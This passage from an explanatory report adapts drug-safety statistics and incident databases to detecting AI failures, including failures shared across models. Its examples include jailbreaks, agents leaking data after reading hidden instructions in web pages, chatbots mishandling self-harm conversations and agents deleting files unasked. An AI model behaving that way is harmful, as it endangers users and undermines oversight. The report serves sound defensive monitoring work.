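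The OECD's method also creates duplicates. The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days after first registering it, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in March, the family sues in June and a court rules the next year, the monitor could list these as three incidents. A language model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones, which should catch some duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues also found that the monitor includes articles about general trends rather than specific incidents.

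Differences in sourcing probably explain more of the gap than duplicates do. Allmendinger and colleagues combined both collections with the AIAAIC repository as of September 2026. They discarded OECD records that involved no actual harm or no contribution from AI, and merged records of the same incident. Of the 9,001 incidents that remained, 2,872 were in the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 came only from the OECD. Some duplicates may have survived, but the news feed clearly includes many incidents that volunteers do not submit.

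The date in an incident database can also be long after the harm began. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median gap was 117 days. That is longer than a quarter, so counting by database date would put at least half of these incidents in a later quarter than the one in which the harm began. Of 3,828 incidents of malicious use, 1,706 had no named organisation that had supplied or used the AI system, so analysts could not compare them by developer.

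Even a carefully cleaned collection of incidents depends on who publishes reports. In Kumar and colleagues' catalogue, 336 records involve an action by a generative AI agent, and 81 of those (24%) involve real harm. One security website supplied 75 of the 336, none involving real harm. Leaving out that website raises the share with real harm to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. These percentages can't show how likely an agent is to cause harm, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

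### Events that nobody records

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public database:

1. Detection: the harm happens in a form that somebody can notice.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises that an AI system failed.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record, and it survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
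6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Losses at each filter multiply. If 70% of events pass each one, only 0.7^6, or about 12%, pass all six.

The filters also let some kinds of harm through more easily than others. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can spread online within hours. Journalists may never report on a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, and its victims may not know that a model was involved.

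Automated monitoring is especially likely to miss incidents at the first filter. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents but only 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. The data come only from Microsoft and end in February 2024, when nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Most of the incidents involved slow or unavailable services, and only 14.5% of the severe incidents that the researchers studied closely involved invalid output. A monitor can easily detect that a service has stopped, but a wrong answer is delivered in the same way as a correct one, so people may find an even larger share of harmful answers. The 38.3% is a share of detected incidents, so it doesn't show how many incidents both people and monitors missed.

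Drug safety researchers can estimate how many harmful reactions go unreported by examining patients or their records intensively and checking how many of the reactions they find were reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

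Scaling up reports with such a figure gives an unreliable estimate of total events, because small differences in the rate change the result greatly. If 94% of events go unreported, 12 reports would represent 200 events. At 82% they would represent about 67, and at 98% they would represent 600, a ninefold range. Reporting also varies greatly between similar harms. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a Canadian study found that doctors and others had reported to the national programme only 4% of cases of a life-threatening skin reaction. In an Australian study of severe skin reactions at a single centre, the figure was 71.6%.

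The drug figures show that most harm can go unreported even in a long-established system, but regulators can't use them to estimate the true number of AI incidents from the number reported. A change in reporting habits could also easily cause a false alarm. If people began reporting 12% of events instead of 6%, the number of reports would double without any increase in events, and 88% of events would still go unreported.

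A method called capture-recapture, which biologists use to count wild animals, seems to offer a way round this. Say one database holds 100 incidents of some kind, another holds 200, and 40 are in both. The second database contains 40% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 40% of all incidents of that kind, the total is 200 / 0.4 = 500, of which 240 are in neither database.

This works only if being in one database does not make an incident more likely to be in the other. AI incident databases don't meet that condition because they draw on the same press. Famous incidents appear in both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small, while private incidents have almost no chance of appearing in either. Kumar and colleagues say their own duplicates can't be used this way, because their sources overlap and they did not sample them at random.

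### Adjusting for use

The analyst's expected count of 12 assumed that people used the eight chatbots as much as before. Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred. If exposure grows, the expected number of reports should grow too.

She can make this adjustment even if developers measure use differently. For example, four of them might count conversations, which have risen by 60%, while the other four count active users, who have risen by 40%. If each group normally accounts for 6 reports, she should now expect 6 × 1.6 = 9.6 from the first and 6 × 1.4 = 8.4 from the second, or 18 in total. If she expects 18 reports, she will see 24 or more by chance about 10% of the time, so the apparent doubling is no longer alarming.

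This requires only that each developer publish its own growth in the same unit each time, and that the number of conversations per user stay roughly constant. Comparing the developers' levels of risk would still require a common unit.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Often no developer publishes the figures, so an analyst must estimate both harm and exposure from outside. Mengesha and colleagues developed their SORT template (subject, opportunity, risk event, timeframe) for this purpose. They rank the evidence for each estimate in four tiers: direct measurement, a combination of indirect sources, expert judgement, and abstention when even experts cannot narrow the range to within a factor of 100.

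Their main example is the earlier question about chatbots that encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when US users seek support. They began with incident databases. Besides the rise from 2 to 12 matching records in the AI Incident Database, they found a rise from 8 to 77 in the OECD monitor between 2024 and 2025. Only six of the 12 records in the AI Incident Database were individual cases. Three were safety tests and three were general accounts covering many people. When the researchers removed general accounts and duplicates from the OECD's records, one was left for 2024 and three for 2025. This reduced a nearly tenfold rise to a threefold rise based on four records, so they used the databases only to set a minimum.

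They then built the main estimate in three steps:

1. **Users.** ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. From its share of web traffic and the roughly 18% of its users who were American, the researchers estimated that US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million to 243 million a week.
2. **Relevant conversations.** OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
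3. **Harmful responses.** From OpenAI's tests, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
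| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Harm per use therefore fell to 1.67 / 3, or about 0.56 of its earlier level, even though total harm rose by two-thirds. The paper misprints the division as 3/1.7, which would mean a rise, but its conclusion is correct and its stated result of 0.55 is correct to within rounding. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per use is falling.

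The greatest weakness is applying OpenAI's published rates to the whole industry. Those rates determine both how many conversations were relevant and how many went badly, even on Google's and Character.AI's products. As of May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

If the true share were 0.3% rather than 0.15% in both years, the harmful and relevant conversations would both double, and harm per use would still fall to 0.56. The fall depends instead on the drop in bad responses from 60% to 8%, which comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models. OpenAI described the test conversations as challenging, so if ordinary ones are easier, the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are too high.

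A different assumption about other companies changes the result noticeably. If their chatbots handled 35% of the relevant conversations in 2025 and still responded badly in 60% of them, the overall harmful share would be

0.65 × 33% + 0.35 × 60% ≈ 43%.

Harm per use would then have fallen only to 0.71 of its earlier level, and there would have been about 5.1 million harmful conversations in 2025. The direction of change is the same, which is somewhat reassuring. But the estimate can't help find a pattern across models, because it assumes that every company's chatbot behaves like ChatGPT.

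To account for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate was probably right to within a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate to within a factor of 1.5, then simulated many possible combinations. The resulting weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating", in which exposure and harm per use both rise.

The method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt, so these weights are not simple probabilities. Without that step, the same inputs give about an 82% chance that harm per use fell and about a 14% chance that it rose. The error factors are rough judgements, and the simulation varies harm and exposure independently even though both depend on the same user numbers.

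### When the data are better or worse

A second example in the same paper uses compulsory reports, which US rules require from companies after certain crashes involving automated driving. The regulator recorded 537 of these crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that driverless cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate of reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

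That is a fall to 0.58 of the earlier level, almost the same as for the chatbots, but here "mitigating" received a weight of 91%. The assumed error in exposure was the same in both cases, since the researchers also had to piece together the mileage from industry figures and Waymo's announcements. The extra confidence came from the crash reports, which let the researchers reduce the assumed error in harm from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.1. Even these reports need cleaning, because several companies may report the same crash.

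Deliberate attacks are much harder to express as a rate, because the exposure is the number of attempts and attackers do not report their failures. When the researchers looked at AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, they found that breaches across the financial sector had risen by about 40% in one annual survey, while those attributed to large firms had fallen from 117 to 50. They thought the fall probably reflected noise and changes in who supplied the data, and judged the trend unclassifiable. Shared jailbreaks pose the same problem. Developers could help by counting the attempts they block, though they would miss any they did not recognise.

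News coverage of AI can substitute for AI use as the denominator of an incident rate. Time magazine attributes part of the rise in incidents in the AI Incident Database to greater media attention. The OECD (2026) reported that incidents in its monitor were increasing in number but stable as a share of all the AI-related events it detected. Using this share removes some of the effect of growing press interest, but the number of news events about AI may grow faster or slower than the use of AI.

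OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the coverage into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share. Calculating these shares requires no data on how much AI is used, and they can show that one kind of failure is becoming more prominent relative to the others. But if every kind of failure doubled at once, every share would stay the same.

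## Drug-safety statistics applied to AI reports

Drug regulators also work with shares of reports, because they rarely know how many people took a drug. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, but nobody files a report when a drug causes no trouble. *A real-world disproportionality analysis of cyclosporine*, a study of an immune-suppressing drug, gives this missing information as the reason for comparing reports about one product with reports about others, a comparison called disproportionality. If nausea makes up 12% of the reports about one drug and 3% of the reports about all others, the first drug deserves a closer look, however many people took it.

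The result is a signal, which justifies a check but does not prove that the drug caused the nausea.

### Three statistics from one table

Say the analyst has 1,000 coded reports about AI models, 100 of them about Model A.

| | Jailbreak reports | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 (a) | 88 (b) | 100 |
| All other models | 30 (c) | 870 (d) | 900 |
| Total | 42 | 958 | 1,000 |

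The simplest statistic is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which divides the share of jailbreaks among A's reports by their share among the other models' reports:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (12 / 100) / (30 / 900) = 3.6.

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) sets three minimum criteria for a signal: at least 3 reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from those expected if the model and the failure were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of at least 4 in just under 5% of cases. Model A's chi-squared value is about 17, and it meets all three criteria.

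Evans and colleagues' criteria produced 481 signals for 15 new drugs in British reports from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the illness the drug was treating, and 17% needed further evaluation. The high share of known side effects is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many side effects the criteria missed.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares jailbreak reports with other reports, rather than with the total:

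ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (12 × 870) / (88 × 30) ≈ 3.95.

Its 95% confidence interval is

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)],

or about 2.0 to 8.0 for Model A. Analysts usually treat a lower limit above 1 as a signal.

The ROR is useful for understanding why these methods can work without exposure. The number of reports in each cell is roughly

use × failure rate × probability that somebody reports the failure.

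Dividing a by b cancels the effect of A's total use and of any general tendency of its developer to report more or less than others. Dividing a/b by c/d cancels the effect of any general tendency for people to report jailbreaks more readily than other failures. The result is A's jailbreak rate relative to its rate of other failures, divided by the same ratio for the other models.

This helps an analyst with incompatible reports. If A's developer had caught only half as many failures of every kind, she would have 6 jailbreaks in 50 reports, which is still 12%. But a difference that affects only one kind of failure at one developer does not cancel. If A's developer buys a better jailbreak detector and changes nothing else, A's PRR for jailbreaks will rise even though A is no less safe.

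The reporting odds ratio (ROR) also depends on how often a model fails in other ways, so it does not directly measure danger. A model with an average jailbreak rate but only a quarter of the usual rate of other failures would have an ROR of 4. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) reports that higher ratios tend to go with higher relative risks in drug data. There is no comparable evidence for AI.

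The third statistic, the information component (IC), compares the number of reports received with the number expected if the model and the failure were unrelated. Jailbreaks make up 42 of all 1,000 reports, so the expected number among A's 100 is 4.2. A common version of the formula, which *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors* applies to cancer drugs, is

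IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(12.5 / 4.7) ≈ 1.4.

An IC of 0 means that the observed number equals the expected one, and each additional point doubles the ratio. The approximate lower limit of its 95% interval, called IC025, is

IC − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^(−3/2).

For Model A this is about 0.43. A value above 0 usually counts as a signal.

In *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* (1998), Bate, Lindquist, Edwards and colleagues developed the method behind the IC for the World Health Organization's (WHO) database, which then held nearly two million reports. In one quarterly update, the method flagged 1,004 drug-reaction pairs that were reported more often than expected. Of these, 307 involved potentially serious reactions. Of those 307, 53 involved new drugs, and 12 of the 53 were missing from the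 three reference sources the team checked. Experts could read the reports behind those 12 pairs far more easily than the roughly 35,000 new reports that arrived each quarter.

The WHO programme has used the method routinely since 1998. *Bayesian confidence propagation neural network* (2007) credits it with early signals of two side effects that doctors now accept: glaucoma from the epilepsy drug topiramate, and withdrawal symptoms in newborns linked to a common class of antidepressants.

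### Shrinking ratios based on few reports

The two 0.5s in the IC formula prevent very small numbers from producing very large ratios. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a single report where 0.01 were expected. The raw ratio is 100, but adding 0.5 to both numbers reduces it to 1.5 / 0.51, or 2.94.

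This method, called Bayesian shrinkage, starts by assuming that ratios are usually near 1 and gives that assumption less weight as reports accumulate. The assumption dominates when there is only one report but has little effect on Model A's 12 reports, where the ratio falls only from 2.86 to 2.66.

*Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (DuMouchel, 1999) uses the data to determine how much to shrink the ratios. Its table of American drug reports covered 1,398 drugs and 952 reactions, or about 1.3 million cells, most containing 0 or 1 reports. As Tan and colleagues explain, the method assumes that drug-reaction pairs come from two groups, a large one with ratios near 1 and a small one with higher ratios. It estimates the size and spread of both groups from the whole table, then uses these estimates to adjust the ratio in each cell. The US Food and Drug Administration has explored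 such methods since 1998, according to Szarfman, Machado and O'Neill.

The thresholds are conventions, and some researchers set stricter ones. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* counted a signal as high-confidence only if it had a PRR and an ROR of at least 3, an IC025 above 0, and a lower limit above 2 for DuMouchel's statistic. EMA says the choice of thresholds affects performance much more than the choice of statistic, and advises each organisation to test thresholds on its own database.

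### One company's labels

Model A's signal depends on how its developer labels the reports. If the developer files six of the 12 jailbreaks under "harmful content", Model A still has 100 reports, but only six of them count as jailbreaks.

| Statistic | All 12 labelled as jailbreaks | Six labelled as something else | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Chi-squared | 16.8 | 1.8 | 4 |
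| ROR, with lower limit | 3.95 (1.96) | 1.85 (0.75) | Lower limit above 1 |
| IC, with lower limit | 1.41 (0.43) | 0.66 (−0.75) | Lower limit above 0 |

The signal disappears on every measure, so a more sophisticated statistic would not have detected it. Shrinkage corrects for small counts but cannot correct for reports counted in the wrong column.

Other companies' labels matter just as much. If A's developer labels all 12 correctly and the others file half of their 30 under other labels, A's PRR doubles to 7.2. Reading and recoding the text, as described earlier, would correct both errors. In drug safety, a shared dictionary called MedDRA does much to keep labels consistent, and EMA reports that screening at the level of MedDRA's preferred terms has worked well.

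### Why a fault in every model disappears

Labels aside, these methods have a more basic problem for anyone looking for cross-model patterns. If jailbreaks make up 12% of the reports about every model, Model A still has 12 in 100, but the other models now have 108 in 900:

PRR = (12 / 100) / (108 / 900) = 1.

The ROR is also 1. The expected number of jailbreak reports for A rises to 12, the number received, so the IC is 0. The results are the same for every other model, so a jailbreak that works on every model in the market produces no signal for any of them.

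The calculation is correct, but the comparison group has the same fault. EMA states the assumption that the other reports should cover a diverse selection of products, most of which have no link to the event. That is reasonable for a database with more than a thousand drugs, since few of them cause glaucoma. It is much less reasonable for AI, because a few developers supply many products and Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

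Drug-safety statistics can miss a fault even if some models don't have it. Suppose ten models have 100 reports each, and jailbreaks normally make up 3.3% of a model's reports but 12% if the model has the fault.

| Models with the fault | PRR of each affected model | IC | Lower limit of IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.41 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.17 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.78 | −0.20 |
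| 8 | 1.2 | 0.22 | −0.76 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.98 |

The evidence against each model weakens as more models share the fault. The IC no longer detects the signal once three models have the fault, and the PRR once four do.

If the analyst suspects a common dependency, she can recover the signal by treating the products that share it as one product. If four affected models share a base model, the group has 48 jailbreaks in 400 reports and the rest have 20 in 600, so the PRR is 3.6 again. This works only if she knows which products use the base model and if enough other products do not use it.

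Drug researchers have statistical tests for whole classes of drugs. One that Tan and colleagues describe tests each drug in the class separately and takes the strongest result, while controlling the overall rate of false alarms. This would not solve the problem, because the expected counts still come from the full table, including the other drugs in the class. If all of them cause the same reaction, each one still makes the others look normal.

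Incompatible labels can also produce a signal against one company for a fault that all models share. Suppose jailbreaks make up 12% of reports for every model, but only A's developer labels all of them correctly, and the others file half of theirs under other labels. A then has 12 jailbreak reports in 100, and the other models appear to have 54 in 900. A's PRR is 2.0 and its chi-squared value is 5.3, so it meets all of Evans and colleagues' criteria. The regulator would investigate the developer with the most accurate records, even though every model has the same jailbreak rate.

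### Comparing one quarter with another

One solution is to use the past as the comparison group. Here are all the reports about ten models in two quarters, with the fault spread evenly among them in the second:

| Quarter | Jailbreak reports | All reports | Share | PRR of each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 1 |
| Later | 120 | 1,000 | 12% | 1 |

Comparing models shows no signal in either quarter. Comparing the quarters gives a ratio of 12% to 2%, or 6, with a 95% interval of about 3.8 to 9.6. This second comparison uses the PRR formula with periods as rows instead of products.

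Drug regulators compare reports from different periods for problems that vary over time. EMA's examples are manufacturing faults, a growing culture of abuse and bacterial resistance. Shared jailbreaks resemble the last two because people pass the techniques on and a defence that worked in March may fail in June.

Shares stay the same if the use of every model doubles, but a burst of unrelated reports can hide a rise. If a cloud outage adds 1,000 complaints to the later quarter, the 120 jailbreaks make up about 6% of the total, and their share rises threefold instead of sixfold. The analyst should therefore test counts as well as shares, and adjust the expected count for growth in use where she can.

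She should also avoid running totals, because they respond slowly to change. If every quarter of the past five years resembled the earlier quarter, she would start with 400 jailbreaks in 20,000 reports. Adding the later quarter would bring the total to 520 in 21,000, raising the cumulative share only from 2% to 2.5%. EMA warns of the same slow response when tracking each product's disproportionality over time. That approach would fail anyway for a fault that hits all models at once, because each model's PRR is 1 both before and after the fault.

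There is also less evidence for time-based methods than for the standard ones. EMA describes them as appealing in theory but says there has been little work on how well they perform, and it recommends ongoing quality checks for anyone who uses them.

### When the categories change between quarters

Comparing reports over time avoids differences between companies but introduces differences between periods, so it depends on categories staying the same. Suppose there were 120 jailbreaks in each of two quarters, but in the first, developers whose forms had no jailbreak category filed 100 of them under "harmful content". If those forms include the category in the second quarter, the recorded count rises from 20 to 120, and the analyst sees a sixfold increase even though the actual number hasn't changed.

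Improving a taxonomy during an outbreak could just as easily cause the opposite error and hide a real increase. If jailbreaks rise from 20 to 120 but 100 of them are filed under a new category, "agent manipulation", the jailbreak count stays at 20 and the ratio is 1.

A fall in a neighbouring category suggests that reports were relabelled. In the false alarm, "harmful content" should drop by about 100 reports as jailbreaks rise by 100. That drop could be a coincidence, so the analyst should also reread some of the older reports under the new rules. In a random sample of 200 of the earlier quarter's 1,000 reports, she should find about 24 jailbreaks if only the labels changed and about 4 if the rise is real. She would rarely confuse these two results, and reading 200 reports takes a few days.

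With nothing but the old category codes, she could not tell a new form from a new attack.

### Failure types and circumstances

If all models have had a fault since release, the analyst has no earlier quarter without it to use for comparison. The analyst may still find the fault by pooling the reports on all models and comparing types of failure across circumstances. For example, 200 of 1,000 reports might involve an agent that had read an outside web page.

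| | Data leaks | Other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had read an outside page | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| No outside page | 32 | 768 | 800 |

Data leaks make up 20% of the reports in the first row and 4% in the second, so the ratio is 5. The ratio would be the same even if all ten models had identical figures and none had a PRR above 1. Instructions hidden in web pages may therefore be causing the leaks, so the analyst should ask for the text of those pages.

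The rows could instead be versions of a software library, languages or attack techniques. Each choice requires a field that some developers may leave blank, and missing entries can distort the ratio. For example, if developers record the web page only when they already suspect it of causing a leak, the ratio will be high because of how they fill in reports.

### Clusters in time

Reports can be suspiciously close together even when their total is normal. The analyst from the earlier examples expects 12 reports a quarter from eight developers, and this quarter she receives 12. But it would be unusual if six of the events had happened in the same week. If 12 events were spread at random over 13 weeks, each week would average about 0.92, and the chance that some calendar week would contain six or more is only about 0.17%. An alarm set at 1% would go off for the weekly cluster but not for the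 quarterly total.

A shared technique makes the cluster more convincing. Six jailbreak reports in one week might be a coincidence, but if five companies report the same unusual technique, such as hiding instructions in a poem, someone has probably published it.

To look for clusters, the analyst needs the date of each event, because a company that files all its reports on one Friday a quarter would otherwise create a false cluster. Vague dates can hide a real one. If half the reports give only the month, six events from one week may look like three.

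### Masking

Heavy reporting about one product can hide a signal about another by raising the background rate. This effect is called masking. In the original table, Model A has a PRR of 3.6. Suppose a popular video then demonstrates a jailbreak of Model B, one of the other models, and B's users submit 60 more jailbreak reports. The other models now have 90 jailbreaks in 960 reports, and A's PRR falls to 1.3, although nothing about A has changed. Leaving B out of the comparison would restore A's signal.

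The COVID-19 vaccines generated so many reports that they distorted signals in Europe's drug-safety database. Recalculating 52 signals without the vaccine reports moved five drug-reaction pairs above the threshold and one below it. But the vaccine reports strengthened more signals than they weakened, because most of them concerned other reactions and so made the reactions being tested look rarer in the rest of the database.

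A's own reports can also mask its signal. If an outage brings 100 more complaints about A, its 12 jailbreaks become 12 in 200 reports, or 6%, and its PRR falls to 1.8, the same drop as when the company mislabelled half of its jailbreaks. A developer that reports only severe incidents may instead have 12 jailbreaks among 40 reports, which raises the PRR to 9. The statistics use all other reports in place of exposure, so they depend on what else each company chooses to report.

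Analysing each type of product separately can prevent misleading comparisons. Suppose all 100 of A's reports concern AI agents, which are more exposed to attack than ordinary chatbots. The other models' 900 reports include 100 about agents, with 12 jailbreaks, and 800 about chatbots, with 18. Jailbreaks then make up 12% of agent reports for both A and the other models. A's PRR among agents is therefore 1, and its original PRR of 3.6 came entirely from the kind of product it powers. EMA reports that such subgroup analysis improves results in large international databases but may not in small ones, where each subgroup contains too few reports.

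Some combinations of product and harm are also impossible. Tan and colleagues mention that a drug taken by mouth cannot cause a reaction at an injection site. Similarly, a text-only model cannot misread an X-ray, so its reports should not count as evidence that misread X-rays are rare.

### Publicity

If a news story makes Model A's users report every kind of problem more often, the effect cancels out in the reporting odds ratio (ROR), but the effect of a story specifically about jailbreaks of Model A does not. If such a story doubles A's jailbreak reports from 12 to 24, they make up 24 of its 112 reports, and its proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for jailbreaks rises from 3.6 to 6.4.

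A news story about jailbreaks in general has almost no effect on comparisons between models, because reports about all of them rise together, but it can badly distort comparisons over time. If the story doubles jailbreak reports from the earlier quarter's 20 to 40, their share of all reports rises from 2% to 3.9% without any new fault. Comparing with the past helps detect failures shared by all models because it doesn't cancel out what they have in common, but for the same reason it also picks up the effects of shared publicity.

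A new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox went on sale in France in March 2017, and the media began to report side effects in July. *AI-based Approach for Safety Signals Detection from Social Networks* (2022) reports that the phrase "side effects" appeared in a health forum's discussions of hormone disorders 8 times in 2016, 183 times in 2017 and 14 times in 2019. The only peak ran from August 2017 to January 2018, after the coverage had begun, but the researchers concluded that early signs were detectable from May. The yearly counts alone can't separate the effect of the new formula from that of the news. The months before July are more informative, and an analyst of AI reports should look for a similar period between a model's update and the first news coverage.

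### Small numbers and models that change every week

Most combinations of model and failure will have few reports. Suppose 3 of a small developer's 25 reports are about jailbreaks, while other models still have 30 in 900. The share is 12% and the PRR is 3.6, as for Model A, and the basic chi-squared value is 5.3. These results just meet Evans and colleagues' criteria. The IC is 1.3, almost the same as Model A's, but its lower limit is −0.74, so it gives no signal. At the other models' rate, a developer with 25 reports would receive three or more about jailbreaks by chance about 5% of the time.

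A 5% risk of error may be acceptable for one comparison, but regulators make many. With 50 models and 40 types of failure, there are 2,000 pairs to test. If each test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the analyst should expect about 50 false signals a quarter even if nothing is wrong. Tan and colleagues criticise the PRR and ROR for producing too many false discoveries because they treat each pair separately. They describe newer methods that control the error rate across the whole table. EMA suggests limiting false alarms by raising the minimum number of reports rather than the required ratio, because a high ratio would exclude genuine but modest risks.

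Frequent updates leave fewer reports for each version of a model. A drug usually stays the same substance for decades, so its reports accumulate. If Model A changes every week, its 100 reports per quarter are spread over 13 versions, with about eight reports per version, including one of a jailbreak. The average version would not reach the minimum of three jailbreak reports, and a faulty version might be replaced before the third arrived.

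Combining the versions gives larger numbers but dilutes the signal from a brief fault. If 12 of the 13 versions have the normal jailbreak share of 3.3% and one has 12%, the share for the quarter is 4%, and the PRR is only 1.2. The analyst could instead group versions by what changed, for instance by combining all those that used the same safety filter. Developers would have to disclose those changes, since they can't be identified from a version number alone.

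### Proposals for AI, and the lack of applications

Several proposals would bring drug-safety practice to AI, but they borrow its reporting systems rather than its statistics. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024), which concerns AI in healthcare, is the most detailed. The term "algorithmovigilance" comes from a 2021 article by Peter Embi and means monitoring the safety of algorithms, as pharmacovigilance does for medicines.

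The paper proposes that patients, clinicians, hospitals, developers and others should be able to file a case report when an AI system causes harm. The report would cover the system's version, the hardware and software around it, the steps that processed the data and the events that led to the error. Hospitals would all use the same terms. Investigators would try to reproduce each failure and remove components one at a time to find the cause. The public could then look up known failures by frequency and severity.

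Balendran and colleagues identify obstacles to using disproportionality statistics such as the PRR, the ROR and the IC, though they do not propose any. AI systems are easier to update than drugs, and their performance depends on more outside factors, including the clinic's working practices and other software. Two hospitals with the same model may therefore have, in effect, different products.

Other proposals go about as far. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a government system for reporting adverse events involving AI, citing the systems for drugs and vaccines. It explains that such systems specify what information to share and in what format. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) also draws on vaccine reporting to argue for combining individuals' reports about AI systems.

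As of December 2026, no published study appears to have calculated a PRR, ROR or IC from a collection of AI incident reports. The most likely exceptions would be studies of AI medical devices, because failures of these devices can enter regulators' existing device databases.

The closest application uses methods from epidemic surveillance rather than drug safety. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) sorts types of AI harm into six phases, such as rare emergence and rapid expansion, and suggests that regulators could use the phases to organise reports under the EU AI Act. It relies partly on changepoint analysis, which looks for dates when the level of a series shifts. Because this method compares levels over time, it could in principle detect a failure that all models share.

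The first test, on self-driving cars, compared phases worked out from the AI Incident Database alone with phases based on the crash reports that companies must file in California. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports that the two agreed barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062. Experts who read the same data found shifts that the statistics had missed. For deepfakes, the analysis found one important shift, in March 2022, but there is no official record to check it against.

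That result concerns one database and one industry, and the study tested phases rather than signals. It still suggests that running a drug-safety formula on press-based records would produce numbers of unknown value. Many of those records don't name a developer, so an analyst could not assign them to a row of the table. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* calls for better exposure data and more precise incident dates, which would also help disproportionality analysis.

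Drug regulators test their alarm thresholds against lists of known side effects, measuring how many are detected, how quickly, and with how many false alarms. AI has no list of known shared failures, and one compiled now would be short. Until there are enough real cases, a regulator could add invented reports of a shared jailbreak to a copy of last year's data, some mislabeled and some undated, and count how many it takes to set off each alarm.

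## Checking a suspected shared failure

When an alarm goes off, the analyst has a group of reports that may be unrelated. To find out, she has to choose which signals to pursue, read the cases behind them, ask developers for their records and try to reproduce the failure. She may also have to warn people before she knows the cause.

### Choosing what to check first

No regulator could check everything. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that evaluators would consider problematic. Many were unsuccessful attempts or happened in tests, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. The EU AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If there were 20,000 episodes and each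 took an hour to read, the whole unit would need about three months to read them, working on nothing else.

The usual approach is to rank signals by severity and spread. For example, an analyst might have three signals on her desk:

- 24 reports of unrequested file deletions, from eight developers
- 3 reports of chatbots recommending ten times the right dose of a drug, from two developers
- 60 reports of agents sending duplicate emails, from one developer

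She should read the three dosage reports first. They are the weakest evidence statistically, but reading them takes an hour and the next wrong dose could kill somebody. The deletions come second because eight developers are involved, and she can probably send the emails back to the company concerned. Coders often disagree about how severe an incident was, so it is safer to rank by the worst harm the failure could plausibly cause than by the harm recorded so far.

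### Asking developers for their records

Reading the cases will rule out some signals, such as those where most of the reports describe the same outage. To check the rest, the analyst needs records that the reports seldom include: the exact input, everything the model had read before that input, the deployer's instructions, the model version and settings, and the tools and libraries connected to the model.

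She should also question developers that reported nothing. An answer of "we found no cases" is useful only if the developer also says how many conversations it searched, how it searched them and which dates they cover.

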